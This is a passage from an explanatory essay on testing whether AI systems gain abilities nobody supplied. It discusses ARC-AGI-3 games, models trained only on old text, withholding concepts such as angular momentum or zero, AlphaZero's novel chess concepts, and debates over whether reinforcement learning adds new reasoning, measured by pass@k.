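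In *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation argued that models reason well only when they already know a lot about the subject and a computer can check the answers, whereas people's reasoning doesn't depend on knowledge in this way. Astra's success at games that require almost no outside knowledge is strong evidence against this claim about models, unless its training included many similar games, in which case the result would fit the claim quite well.

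### What the games leave out

The designers also helped players by making the first level easy to introduce the main idea of the game, much as a teacher starts with simple exercises. On the graded reading of transfer, the designers deserve a little of the credit for what players learn. But human players got the same help, and an easy level does not state the rules.

In another harness, PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run code, and its play there shows what it learned and what it probably already knew. In a public maze game, it first wrote a program to navigate. When it met guards, it wrote another for combat, and when it met moving patrols, it wrote a third to predict them. Textbooks contain many methods for solving mazes, so Astra presumably learned those in training, but it had to watch these guards and patrols to find out how they behaved.

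Players must retain what they learn until the end of a game, because the later levels depend on the earlier ones, but the test doesn't check whether they remember any of it afterwards. The people in the study played each game only once, so they didn't have to remember it either. The foundation could test for longer retention by bringing players back a week later to try a new level of the same game without replaying the earlier ones.

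The games also cover a narrow range of situations. Their rules differ, but the player always has a handful of possible moves, unlimited time to think and a definite way to win. They are harder to learn than board games in one respect, since the player doesn't know the rules and can't practise for millions of rounds. The imaginary champion that taught itself board games might therefore fail. But a machine that could learn any grid game and nothing else would get 100%, so the score can't show that a system meets the breadth clause. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger similarly say that the whole series was meant to detect the bare minimum of fluid intelligence, not AGI.

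ARC Prize agrees that Astra's score does not make it AGI, though it considers the result meaningful progress towards generalisation. It notes that the games are tightly bounded, that the same move in the same situation always has the same effect, and that each game has a fixed goal, whereas the real world is more complicated and open-ended. It wants its next tests to examine open-ended innovation and whether AI can improve itself. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027 and to aim it at the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas and not just known ones.

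Such a test would come closer to the acquisition definition, but it would be harder to score. The designer of an ARC-AGI-3 game knows what counts as winning, and a computer can count the moves. If a task calls for an idea that nobody has had, the tester has no answer to compare it with and needs another way to judge whether the idea is good.

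## Can it be tested by withholding knowledge?

A tester can get round this problem by choosing an idea that people already have, removing it from all of the system's training data, and seeing whether the trained system comes up with it anyway. The tester knows what a good answer looks like, and the system has nowhere to copy it from.

Asking an ordinary language model to rediscover relativity would prove little, because its training text describes how Einstein did it. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how much such knowledge can matter. A model with 20 billion parameters (adjustable settings) had to say which of two rival theories reinterpreted the old picture, in three episodes from the history of science and two invented ones. It was right 87% of the time with the real names and 48% with disguised names, about the same as guessing. The test was small, and the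 model still picked Einstein's theory over Lorentz's every time when the names were disguised, perhaps because it recognised the case.

### The Einstein test

In February 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis described a test of this kind at an AI summit in New Delhi. Developers would train a language model only on what people knew by 1911, then see whether it could discover general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis thinks this could test for AGI, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily that draws on a report in *Nature*.

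A fuller protocol, known as the Einstein Test, does not fix the discovery in advance:

1. The developers hand over the design of their system and the procedure for training it.
2. A committee of experts then chooses a historical breakthrough and collects everything people knew before it. The system may not learn from anything else.
3. The testers tell the system which problem scientists faced at the time, without drawing attention to clues that only later turned out to matter.
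4. The system can ask for experimental results. The testers provide them if scientists of the period could have obtained them. If not, the system can propose another experiment, and the testers have to carry it out.
5. The system passes if its solution is formally equivalent to the historical one, or better.

Developers can't build in hints for a discovery that nobody has chosen yet. The fourth step suits the acquisition definition, which allows a system to get information from outside. But the definition concerns lasting abilities, so the testers should also check that the system can use its theory, for instance to calculate Mercury's orbit.

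### Models trained on old text

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a 3.3-billion-parameter model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. He described to it physical effects already observable at the time, hoping it would arrive at quantum mechanics and relativity. One was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. But Zhang reports that it usually failed, and mostly imitated the language of its sources without grasping how the effects were related.

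Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters, was the largest model of this kind that its makers knew of in April 2026. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe training it on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English from before 1931. They also trained a "modern twin" on text from the web, using the same design and amount of computing.

Digital computers did not exist in 1930, so the researchers tested whether models trained on the old text could learn to program. They showed each model a few functions in the programming language Python, then gave it a hundred attempts at each new problem. These models solved far fewer problems than modern models of the same design, although the larger of them did slightly better. Every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to an example. In the most interesting case, the researchers showed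 the model a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write one to decode it. It did this by copying the code and changing a plus sign to a minus.

This is a modest achievement, since the examples supplied nearly all the code. But the model had to infer that decoding required subtraction, because subtraction undoes addition. On the graded reading of transfer, that step counts as the model's own contribution.

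We can't infer much about language models in general from either model's failures, because both are small by current standards and there is too little old text to train a large one well. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists two similar projects: Ranke-4B, trained on 80 billion tokens, and TypewriterLM, trained on 54 billion. By comparison, Meta trained its one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on up to 9 trillion tokens, about 35 times Talkie's total.

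The old text is also in poor condition. A model trained on conventional computer transcriptions of scanned pages learns only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raises this to about 70%. Levine and colleagues think they can collect over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would still be far behind those of late 2026.

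### Later knowledge leaks in

A library with a cutoff date can contain misdated books, or old books with modern introductions and footnotes. Levine and colleagues used a program to filter out documents with anachronistic phrases, but an earlier version of Talkie could still name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list some of his laws. The 13-billion-parameter version contained information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Transcribing the pages with newer AI tools would reduce spelling errors, but the tools sometimes insert modern facts.

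Later knowledge can also enter after the main training. To make Talkie better at conversation, the researchers had one modern Claude model grade its answers and another hold practice conversations with it. They admit that this influenced its behaviour, and an earlier version answered in numbered lists after such training. A fair test of discovery should therefore use the version from before this stage, even though it can only continue a text and is harder to question.

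Testers can check whether later knowledge has leaked into a model by asking it about events after its cutoff. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) asks about 2,344 events from before and after the cutoff. It points out that ignorance of later events is evidence against a leak only if the model can recall earlier ones, since a model that remembers nothing would also fail the questions about later events.

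Another method is to measure how much a description of each event surprises the model. Talkie's surprise rises after 1930, as expected. But *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model of classical Chinese, found that surprise at events after 1840 also rose in models with no such cutoff. One of those models had been trained on a collection that included a text used in the test. So a rise in surprise does not prove that a cutoff worked.

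Even a perfect search for later events would not show that a model's training data was free of the idea being tested. The data might contain nothing about the First World War and still include a footnote about curved spacetime.

### Where does an idea end?

Benson-Tilsen once suggested removing a single concept from a model's training data instead of everything after a certain date. Developers would delete all mention of angular momentum but leave in momentum and rotation. If the model could then answer questions about angular momentum, given some examples and time to think, he would be surprised and impressed.

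Angular momentum measures how much turning motion a body has about a point. It is written

**L** = **r** × **p**,

where **r** is an arrow from the point to the body and **p** is the body's momentum, its mass times its velocity. The sign × stands for the cross product, which combines two arrows into a third at right angles to both. If the body is moving at right angles to **r**, the size of **L** is simply distance times momentum. Suppose a comet is three times as far from the Sun at the far end of its orbit as at the near end. It moves a third as fast there, because its angular momentum about the Sun stays the same.

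A reader of the proposal expected a good reasoning model to pass, because given several problems to which angular momentum applied, it would find that **r** × **p** recurred. But this would be much easier for a model that already knew the cross product, which raises the question of whether to withhold that too. Benson-Tilsen looked briefly into the history and found that people had worked on angular momentum in great detail well before anyone explicitly developed the cross product. He concluded that his example was underspecified and confused, and that most concepts are similarly spread out over intellectual history.

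Kepler's law of equal areas raises the same difficulty. Under this law, a line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, which is conservation of angular momentum in geometrical form. A model trained on the law already has an important case of the idea, but removing the law from the training data would also require removing a lot of ordinary astronomy.

A tester can withhold different amounts of knowledge and compare the results, though there may be no single correct amount to withhold. One model could lack only angular momentum, another the cross product as well, and a third Kepler's law too. If only the first model, which still has the cross product, finds angular momentum, the cross product supplied an important part of the idea. This fits the graded reading of transfer, which doesn't need a sharp boundary around the idea.

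*Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) proposes deleting a result from a model that has learned it. The tester would first list the result's "forget-closure", which contains every statement and paraphrase of it, the smaller results that lead to it, and any longer chain of reasoning from which the model could reconstruct it. After making the model forget all of these, the tester would ask it to derive the result again using only certain axioms and tools. One of Yang's examples is the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm, a fast way to find a word in a long text. A computer could check the model's version on hidden test cases.

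This would avoid the shortage of old text, because the tester could use a large modern model. But deciding what the model should forget is no easier. If the forget-closure contained everything that entails a theorem, it would include the axioms, and the model would have nothing to reason from. Yang avoids this by exempting permitted axioms, but the tester must still decide which axioms to permit.

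Current unlearning methods also tend to hide knowledge rather than remove it, and a little further training or a well-chosen prompt can bring it back. A model that seemed to rediscover the algorithm might therefore have retained it all along. Yang suggests checking for this by asking paraphrased questions and examining the model's internal activity, but the paper is a proposal and reports no results.

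### Three models instead of one

A single model that fails to find a missing idea may be unable to discover it, or too small to understand it at all. A tester can distinguish these cases with three models of the same design and size:

- The withheld model trains on text without angular momentum.
- The twin trains on the same amount of text with angular momentum left in.
- The taught model is a copy of the withheld model that gets a lesson on angular momentum after its main training.

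All three answer the same questions about spinning skaters and orbiting comets. The withheld model answers them twice, before and after practising on problems that involve angular momentum but never mention it. The imaginary scores below show how a tester could interpret the results.

| Withheld model, before practice | Withheld model, after practice | Twin | Taught model | Most likely explanation |
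|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 90% | 90% | The withheld model acquired the ability |
| 80% | 80% | 90% | 90% | The idea leaked in |
| 10% | 10% | 15% | 15% | The models are too small |
| 10% | 10% | 90% | 90% | The model can use the idea but did not find it |
| 10% | 10% | 90% | 15% | The cut removed something else that the idea depends on |

The twin shows whether models of this size can do the task at all. If the twin fails, the withheld model's failure is not evidence that it can't acquire new abilities. To distinguish acquisition from leakage, the tester compares the withheld model's two scores, because a leaked idea should help from the start.

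However, a high first score could also mean that the model worked the idea out during its main training. The tester can check by asking which letter physicists use for angular momentum (*L*), a convention no one could work out. A model that answers correctly has probably seen the idea somewhere.

The tester can also use the lesson to measure what share of the work a teacher saves. If the untaught model needs 400 practice problems to reach 80%, and the taught model needs work equivalent to 20 problems, including the lesson, the teacher saves 95% of the work.

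*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) applies much of this design to small models trained to predict chess moves. When a player's king is in check (under attack), only a move that ends the attack is legal. The researchers let some models read games that contained checks but did not train them to predict the replies. They compared these models with a fully trained twin and later restored the missing training.

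A withheld model with 64 million parameters gave 48% of its probability to moves that would have been legal if the king had not been in check, compared with 2% for the twin. So the withheld model had not learned the rule, but it had learned a good deal about how to reply. When there were at least two legal replies, its highest-rated legal reply was the move from the actual game in 64% of positions, compared with 68% for the twin and 30% by chance.

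At their most advanced stage, the withheld models then learned the rule from less than 1% of the data that a new model needed, or up to 7.5% counting a warm-up period. To test whether they would learn any rule that quickly, Marosi and Antal also taught them a false one, in which a fixed scheme replaced each correct move with another. New models learned both rules equally fast, but the withheld models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data for the false rule as for the true one, so they had evidently learned something about escaping from check without any training on it.

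The researchers also trained models only on games in which no check ever occurred. They then showed these models pairs of positions in which the same two moves were possible, but the legal one in the first position was illegal in the second. The largest model preferred the legal move both times in 78% of pairs, compared with at least 93% for fully trained models. However, the rules of chess never let a player leave the king under attack, whether or not it is already in check. Every training game therefore still followed the rule, and excluding games with check removed only one of its uses. The result doesn't clearly show an ability that no source supplied.

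More training did not make up for the missing lessons either, since the models that lacked them fell further behind their counterparts as both improved. But these models were trained only on finished games and had no chance to experiment, whereas a beginner who tries an illegal move finds out when the opponent objects.

In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) tried to withhold the concept of zero. They trained models the size of GPT-2, the 2019 language model, on sums such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13. Zero appeared only as the last digit of answers such as 10 or 20. Some of the models had first learned English from text without numerals or mathematical symbols. None of the models could solve problems such as 3 − 3 or 2 + 6 + 0, and two larger models, each with about a billion parameters, did no better.

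But the models could learn about zero from examples. With 64 examples among 10,000 sums, the model that knew English got over 60% of the zero problems right, and with 1,024 it got over 90%. It needed about half as many examples as a model that had learned no English. In the table's terms, these models could use the idea of zero but did not find it.

The test was hard partly because the models had to guess a convention. Someone who has seen 0 only at the end of 10 may know that three sheep minus three sheep leaves no sheep, but not that this is written "0". The models also had to answer without first working anything out in writing, so the result is weak evidence about modern reasoning models.

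Comparing a filtered model with its unfiltered twin can also show that filtering failed to remove the knowledge. *Under the Influence* (2026) compares models trained with and without the data for particular points of grammar or facts. With enough training, removing the data brought accuracy down to chance or below for every point of grammar except one. The filter probably missed some examples of that one. Removing the data for facts had much less effect. When the models trained on one set of texts, the full model learned only 52 facts that the filtered one did not. When they trained on Wikipedia, the difference was 261. Without the comparison, a tester might have credited the filtered models with discovering the facts they still knew.

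### The leap and the deduction

Even if the knowledge is fully withheld, the test may measure the wrong part of a discovery. Zahavy (2026, *LLMs can't jump*) argues that the hardest part of developing general relativity was choosing its axioms, rather than proving what followed from them. On this account, language models are good at deduction and induction but can't do abduction, the invention of an explanation for something surprising.

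Einstein had almost no data to generalise from. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that gravity makes all bodies fall alike, as Newton's theory required. The only known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had blamed on an undiscovered planet. A system that changed its theory only to reduce its errors would have had hardly any reason to replace Newton's. In 1907 Einstein had what he later called his happiest thought, that acceleration mimics gravity. Someone in a closed lift accelerating upwards in space would feel pressed to the floor and could not tell this from weight.

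He published that idea in the same year, so a library that ends in 1911 contains the leap that Zahavy considers most important. Einstein still had to realise, in 1912, that he needed the mathematics of curved space, but much of the remaining work was a search for equations that fitted his principles. In 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came very close, then gave up the right approach because they wrongly thought it contradicted Newton's theory where gravity is weak. Einstein took two more years to correct the mistake. Zahavy accepts that a modern model could plausibly have done this later work, including finding the mistake. To test for the leap, Hassabis would have to move his cutoff to before 1907.

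Hla's cutoff was early enough, but he gave his model the thought experiment with the lift. If the model had produced general relativity, Einstein would still have supplied the leap. The question can also introduce hindsight. A prompt that asks for a theory of gravity consistent with relativity points to a problem that few physicists in 1907 thought urgent. The tester could measure the effect of such a hint by running the test with and without it, as with the cross product.

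Zahavy's evidence that language models can't make such leaps is weaker than his account of Einstein's. He grants that a model could notice that Newton's instant attraction at a distance conflicted with newer field theories, so it would have had a problem to work on even without bad predictions. He also cites an experiment in which a model trained on orbits failed to find the law behind them. Zhang reports that it produced a different wrong law of gravity for each set of planets. But that model learned only to predict orbits. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-6 Astra regularly had to guess a hidden rule from a few surprising results, which is abduction on a small scale. A rule for a grid game is far easier to guess than a new theory of gravity, but the games count against the claim that language models lack the ability altogether.

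Max Planck's work might make a fairer test. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) describes how Planck in 1900 faced a clear failure of classical physics, whose predictions about the radiation from hot bodies contradicted observation. A model with a knowledge cutoff in 1899 would have a definite error to explain, but explaining it would still require a leap, since Planck had to suppose that energy comes in separate packets.

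### Who would pass?

Almost no one could discover general relativity from the books available in 1906, so requiring it of every generally intelligent system would be absurd. Even Einstein needed eight years and a friend's help with the mathematics. Discovering zero would be a hard test too, since Zeng and colleagues count more than 2,400 years between the first Babylonian symbol for an empty place and a formal definition of zero as a number.

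A pass would be much stronger evidence than a failure, as in tests of whether animals can reinvent a behaviour they have never seen. It would show that the system had gained at least one difficult ability that nobody gave it, provided that none of the withheld knowledge had leaked in. But rediscovering one theory in physics would not show breadth. The tester would have to withhold ideas from several unrelated fields, and might have to train another set of models for each field.

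A better test would withhold ideas that ordinary people find for themselves, such as counting on from the larger of two numbers when adding. But people have written down almost all of these ideas, often in passing, so they are even harder to remove from a large body of text than general relativity is.

Invented worlds avoid that difficulty. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) recommends testing AI systems in artificial worlds with hidden laws as an alternative to the 1911 test. The British research agency ARIA took up a similar idea in *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026), to see whether models can infer new rules or only simple consequences of what they have seen. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) divides a physicist's work into four steps and scores each separately, which could show whether a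 model fails at the leap or at the deduction.

A model could be asked to work out the laws of a newly invented world, which no older text could reveal, and people could take the same test. But the designer will probably build those laws from familiar concepts such as forces, fields and conserved quantities. A model that knows real physics may then only need to work out which concepts the designer used. Physicists in 1900 could not have discovered that energy comes in packets this way, because that idea was not yet among the concepts they knew.

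## Does training produce abilities that the sources lacked?

Keeping an idea out of a system's training data is hard, but a tester can often find out what the data contained and compare the trained system with its sources. The comparison is easiest for board games, because a program can start with only the rules.

### Go with and without human games

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, started from human games. Scientific American reports that it analysed millions of moves by expert players and also played many games against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules. After three days of training, it beat the original AlphaGo 100 games to 0, according to Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017).

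*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* describes how the program taught itself:

1. A neural network looks at a position, suggests moves and estimates who will win.
2. A search program uses the suggestions to look ahead, and so usually finds better moves than the network suggested.
3. The program plays against itself, using the moves that the search chooses.
4. Training adjusts the network so that it predicts the search's choices and the winner of each game.
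5. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle starts again.

No human strategy enters this cycle. Some of the strategies the program found probably resembled ones people already knew, but the program found those by itself too, so they count just as much under the acquisition definition.

AlphaGo Zero also can't have copied its full strength from people, since it beat the original AlphaGo, which had already beaten one of the best human players. But its score against AlphaGo doesn't measure how much learning from human games limits a program, because the two programs also differed in design, with AlphaGo using several networks and AlphaGo Zero only one.

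### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

AlphaZero learned chess in the same way and became stronger than any person. That could mean that it had new ideas, or only that it calculated further with old ones. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for the ideas themselves. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity, so that a position's activity lies further along this direction the more strongly the concept applies. Their search had four stages:

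1. They chose positions in which two versions of AlphaZero of different strength preferred different moves.
2. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines it had considered and rejected. They then looked for a simple direction along which the chosen line scored higher at every step.
3. They checked whether another program could learn the concept. They trained a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, then tested that version on new ones. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.
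4. They measured how new each remaining concept was, and eliminated another 27.1%.

To measure novelty, they took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. They ran both sets through AlphaZero's network and worked out the main patterns of internal activity in each. Then they tried to reconstruct each concept from a limited number of these patterns. The novelty score is

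(error using patterns from human games) − (error using patterns from AlphaZero's games).

They kept a concept only if the score was positive however many patterns they used.

A positive score means that AlphaZero's games express the concept better than human games do, but the concept may still be present in human games. A concept would pass if the error were 0.30 for human games and 0.29 for AlphaZero's. The score also depends on which positions people reach, not on what they are thinking, so an idea that grandmasters know but seldom get to use could look new.

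Four grandmasters then tried a set of puzzles based on the concepts unaided, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried a new set based on the same concepts. A move counted as correct if AlphaZero would have played it.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Each set had only 12 or 16 puzzles, so the improvements amount to between one and five extra correct answers. The study also had no comparison group that practised on ordinary puzzles. Some of the improvement may have come from getting used to AlphaZero's style, or from an easier second set.

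The players' comments are more informative. The grandmasters called some of the moves "something new" and "not natural". In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to the natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance left Black's king slightly exposed, and in one variation White could exploit this four moves later by giving up the queen for a knight and a bishop. Chess players have long used bishops to provoke pawns, but Schut and colleagues think the planned sacrifice was new. It won nothing immediately and went against the usual advice about what the pieces are worth.

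AlphaZero's ideas therefore seem to have been mostly new combinations of familiar ones, applied in positions where a trained player would have followed a rule of thumb. They still count as AlphaZero's own under the acquisition definition because nobody supplied the combinations or their parts, whereas the people who learned them from AlphaZero gained an ability by transfer.

### Outplaying the players it copied

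A model can surpass people by imitation alone, which is more surprising than surpassing them through self-play. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained models on records of human games from the chess website Lichess. The models learned only to predict the next character in the record, without being given the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

The researchers trained three models on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively, then tested them against the chess program Stockfish. The first two models reached a rating of about 1500, well above any player in their training data, but the third did not surpass its sources.

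The explanation is that weak players make different mistakes from one another. Suppose that in some position each player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise plays one of six bad moves, each 10% of the time. A perfect imitator would also find the best move only 40% of the time. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under simple assumptions, such an imitator cannot outperform the best of the players it copies, because its expected result is the average of theirs.

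But a model's users can tell it to favour its likeliest answers. They do this by lowering a setting called the temperature, *τ*, which changes each probability *p* in proportion to

*p*<sup>1/*τ*</sup>.

At *τ* = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At *τ* = 0.5 they are squared and rescaled, so the best move gets 0.16 / (0.16 + 6 × 0.01), or about 73%. At the lowest temperature in the experiment, 0.001, the model would play the best move almost every time. This works like a vote among the players on each move, which the best move wins because the players' mistakes are spread over many different moves.

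The same method can combine specialists. If one player is good at openings and another at endgames, and both play at random elsewhere, the vote will follow the one who is good at the current phase of the game. But the method fails when players share a mistake. If half of them make the same mistake in a position, a model at low temperature will make it every time. Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity in its data.

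No single player could have taught the first model to play at 1500, so it didn't get the whole ability from any one of them. It also had to generalise from the games it had seen rather than just count votes, because after about move 15 those games don't cover most of the positions that can arise. Even so, this is weak evidence of a capacity to acquire new abilities, because the voting only removed the players' mistakes. Unlike self-play, voting can't discover a good move that none of the players would make.

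Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, distinguish three ways for a model to outperform its sources. "Skill denoising" removes the sources' errors, "skill selection" relies on whichever source is good at the task, and "skill generalization" produces an ability that none of the sources had. For example, if one source knows who wrote a novel and another knows where that writer was born, a model might combine the two facts to say where the novel's author was born, which neither source could do. Abreu and colleagues tested this with simulated experts who each knew part of a network of facts, and found that several kinds of diversity in the data help a model surpass the experts. Skill generalization is the most relevant to the acquisition definition, although joining two facts is only a small step beyond the sources.

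### How to count attempts

Language models learn by imitation in pretraining and then often by reinforcement learning, so researchers can test the same model before and after the second stage. If the only feedback in that stage is a grade on each answer, any method that first appears afterwards may be a new ability.

A model gives different answers when it tries a problem several times. Researchers therefore use a measure called pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. To estimate it, they let the model make *n* attempts, count the number *c* that are correct, and ask how often a random selection of *k* attempts would include a correct one:

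pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Suppose a model makes 10 attempts and 2 are correct. There are C(10, 3) = 120 ways to choose three attempts, and C(8, 3) = 56 of them contain only wrong answers. So pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53, while pass@1 is 0.2. Researchers average these scores over a set of problems.

Pass@1 measures how reliably a model solves problems in one attempt, while pass@*k* for a large *k* shows which problems it can solve at all if someone checks many answers.

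### The case that nothing new appears

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this measure to compare base models with the same models after reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. The trained models were much better on the first attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. The pattern was similar in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures.

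One experiment followed a model with seven billion parameters through training and tested it on 821 mathematics problems that it had not practised on.

| Training steps | Solved on the first attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled one model's reliability but reduced the number of problems it could solve at all. Given enough attempts, the base model solved 23 of 30 competition problems. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a sample of programming problems, however, the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model never solved.

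A base model might get some mathematics answers right by luck, so the researchers read its reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved. In one set of 25 problems, they found at least one correct line of reasoning for 24. They also found that the base model assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions to two problems. They concluded that the training had made good solutions more frequent without adding new ones.

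Distillation had a different effect. A model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning beat its base model however many attempts both were given. This is awkward for anyone who hopes that language models will acquire abilities by themselves, because the exclusion clause discounts distillation, the method that clearly extended what a model could do.

Yue and colleagues suggest why self-play produced new strategies in Go and this training did not. Go has few enough moves for a program to start at random and stumble on good ones. There are so many possible texts that a language model starting at random would almost never earn a reward. Pretraining solves this problem by giving the model sensible things to try. But the model then tries mostly what its pretraining data made likely, and later training reinforces whichever of those attempts succeed.

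### Was the ability already there?

The answer depends on how many attempts the model is allowed. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving the problem within *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

| Chance on each attempt | 1 attempt | 256 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 8 | 12.5% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 23% | Almost 100% |
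| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 1% |

A model that has a one in a thousand chance of solving a problem will probably fail if it gets one attempt, but will almost certainly succeed at least once in ten thousand. Yue and colleagues point out that, with an astronomical number of attempts, even a program that picked words at random would eventually write the right solution. That wouldn't mean the program already had the ability to do mathematics. They answer that their base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number to run.

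That is a reasonable limit for deciding whether the model could already produce a solution, but one success in 256 attempts hardly amounts to an ability. A basketball player who scores from the halfway line once in 200 throws gains an ability if she practises until she scores nine times out of ten, even though she could already make every movement involved. Unlike a reliable model, a base model also needs somebody to pick out its one correct answer.

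So reinforcement learning can give a model an ability even if it only makes the model produce old solutions more often. The checking program supplied a verdict but no method, so the model's reliability came from its own practice. The methods probably came from human text. On the graded reading of transfer, the model therefore deserves credit for part of the ability.

### The replies

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training could surpass the base model. *ProRL*, by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, argues that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* argues that models learn new skills in reinforcement learning by composing old ones. For example, a model might be able to reverse a word and to replace each letter with the next one in the alphabet, but fail to do both in turn. If it learned to combine them through practice in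 which it was told only whether its answers were right, it would have built a new ability from old ones, as people often do.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that the falling scores for many attempts hide real gains. During training, a model typically tries each problem eight times. If just one attempt succeeds, its estimated chance of success per attempt is 1 in 8, which makes its chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) almost 100%. More practice on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it keeps shifting the model away from alternative solutions and towards the one it favours. As a result, the model can stop solving problems that it used to solve occasionally.

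The researchers tracked the problems that a base model with seven billion parameters had failed in all 256 attempts. Some of these became solvable during ordinary training, but a larger number of other problems became unsolvable, so the total number of solvable problems fell. Luck could explain part of the gain, since a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem will often fail 256 times and then succeed at least once in the next 256 attempts. The researchers therefore also analysed how much their results might vary by chance.

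In a further experiment, the model was trained only on problems that it had just failed in all eight attempts. Its pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder tests. The model had no correct answers to imitate, so training could only make its wrong answers less likely, which made other answers more likely. This is a good example of learning without transfer, because marking an answer wrong reveals very little about the correct one.

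Chen and colleagues used this finding to design a training method that excludes problems the model can already solve. On one set of competition problems, it raised pass@1 from 7.4% to 9.9% and pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3%. On three other sets, pass@256 stayed the same or rose by less than half a percentage point. The method therefore prevents most of the losses, but there is little evidence that it adds many new solutions.

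Another method has produced larger gains, but with a teacher's help. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that under a common training method, a model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails. The method scores each attempt against the average of its group, so if all of them get zero, none is better than average. To get the model started, they gave it a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of what it could solve, then trained it with reinforcement learning. They did this three times.

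Across five models, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points on average, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Twenty solutions are far fewer than the thousands that distillation often uses, and the models went on to solve many problems that the teacher had not shown them. But the teacher's solutions included explicit ways of reasoning, such as exploring several paths and checking for consistency, so some of the improvement was transfer, though the experiment doesn't show how much.

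Rewards for partial progress can also give away a solution one step at a time, like the lock whose dials click at each correct digit. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to teach a small model a behaviour that it produced only about 0.5% of the time. Rewarding only complete success did not work, but rewarding partial progress as well raised the rate to nearly 50%. In a related experiment on reasoning problems, however, the model combined partial steps into valid solutions that differed from those it had seen before. This is better evidence of something new, because the rewards did not spell out those solutions.

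Other researchers have looked inside the models, with mixed results. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports that 13 internal features connected with reasoning were close to zero early in training and grew steadily, and it treats them as behaviours that the training built from scratch. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that training changed which answers the model gave but not how it represented arithmetic errors. Both can be right, since a model might develop a new habit of reasoning and still recognise mistakes as before.

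Two other papers support the original finding about losses. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) found that the losses occur mainly on problems the base model rarely solves, where training can commit the model to a different approach and lose the correct one. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the first attempt by about two points but lowered success within 64 attempts by about three. The same paper notes that a model can, in principle, find by chance a strategy that no demonstration contains, such as adding a step to check its work.

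Yue and colleagues were therefore right that ordinary training mostly makes existing solutions more reliable, but wrong if they meant that it never produces new ones. New solutions seem to be rare unless a teacher or a carefully designed reward helps. These experiments used fairly small models (at most 32 billion parameters in Yue and colleagues' case), so the proportion of new solutions may be different in the much stronger models that have since solved open problems in mathematics.

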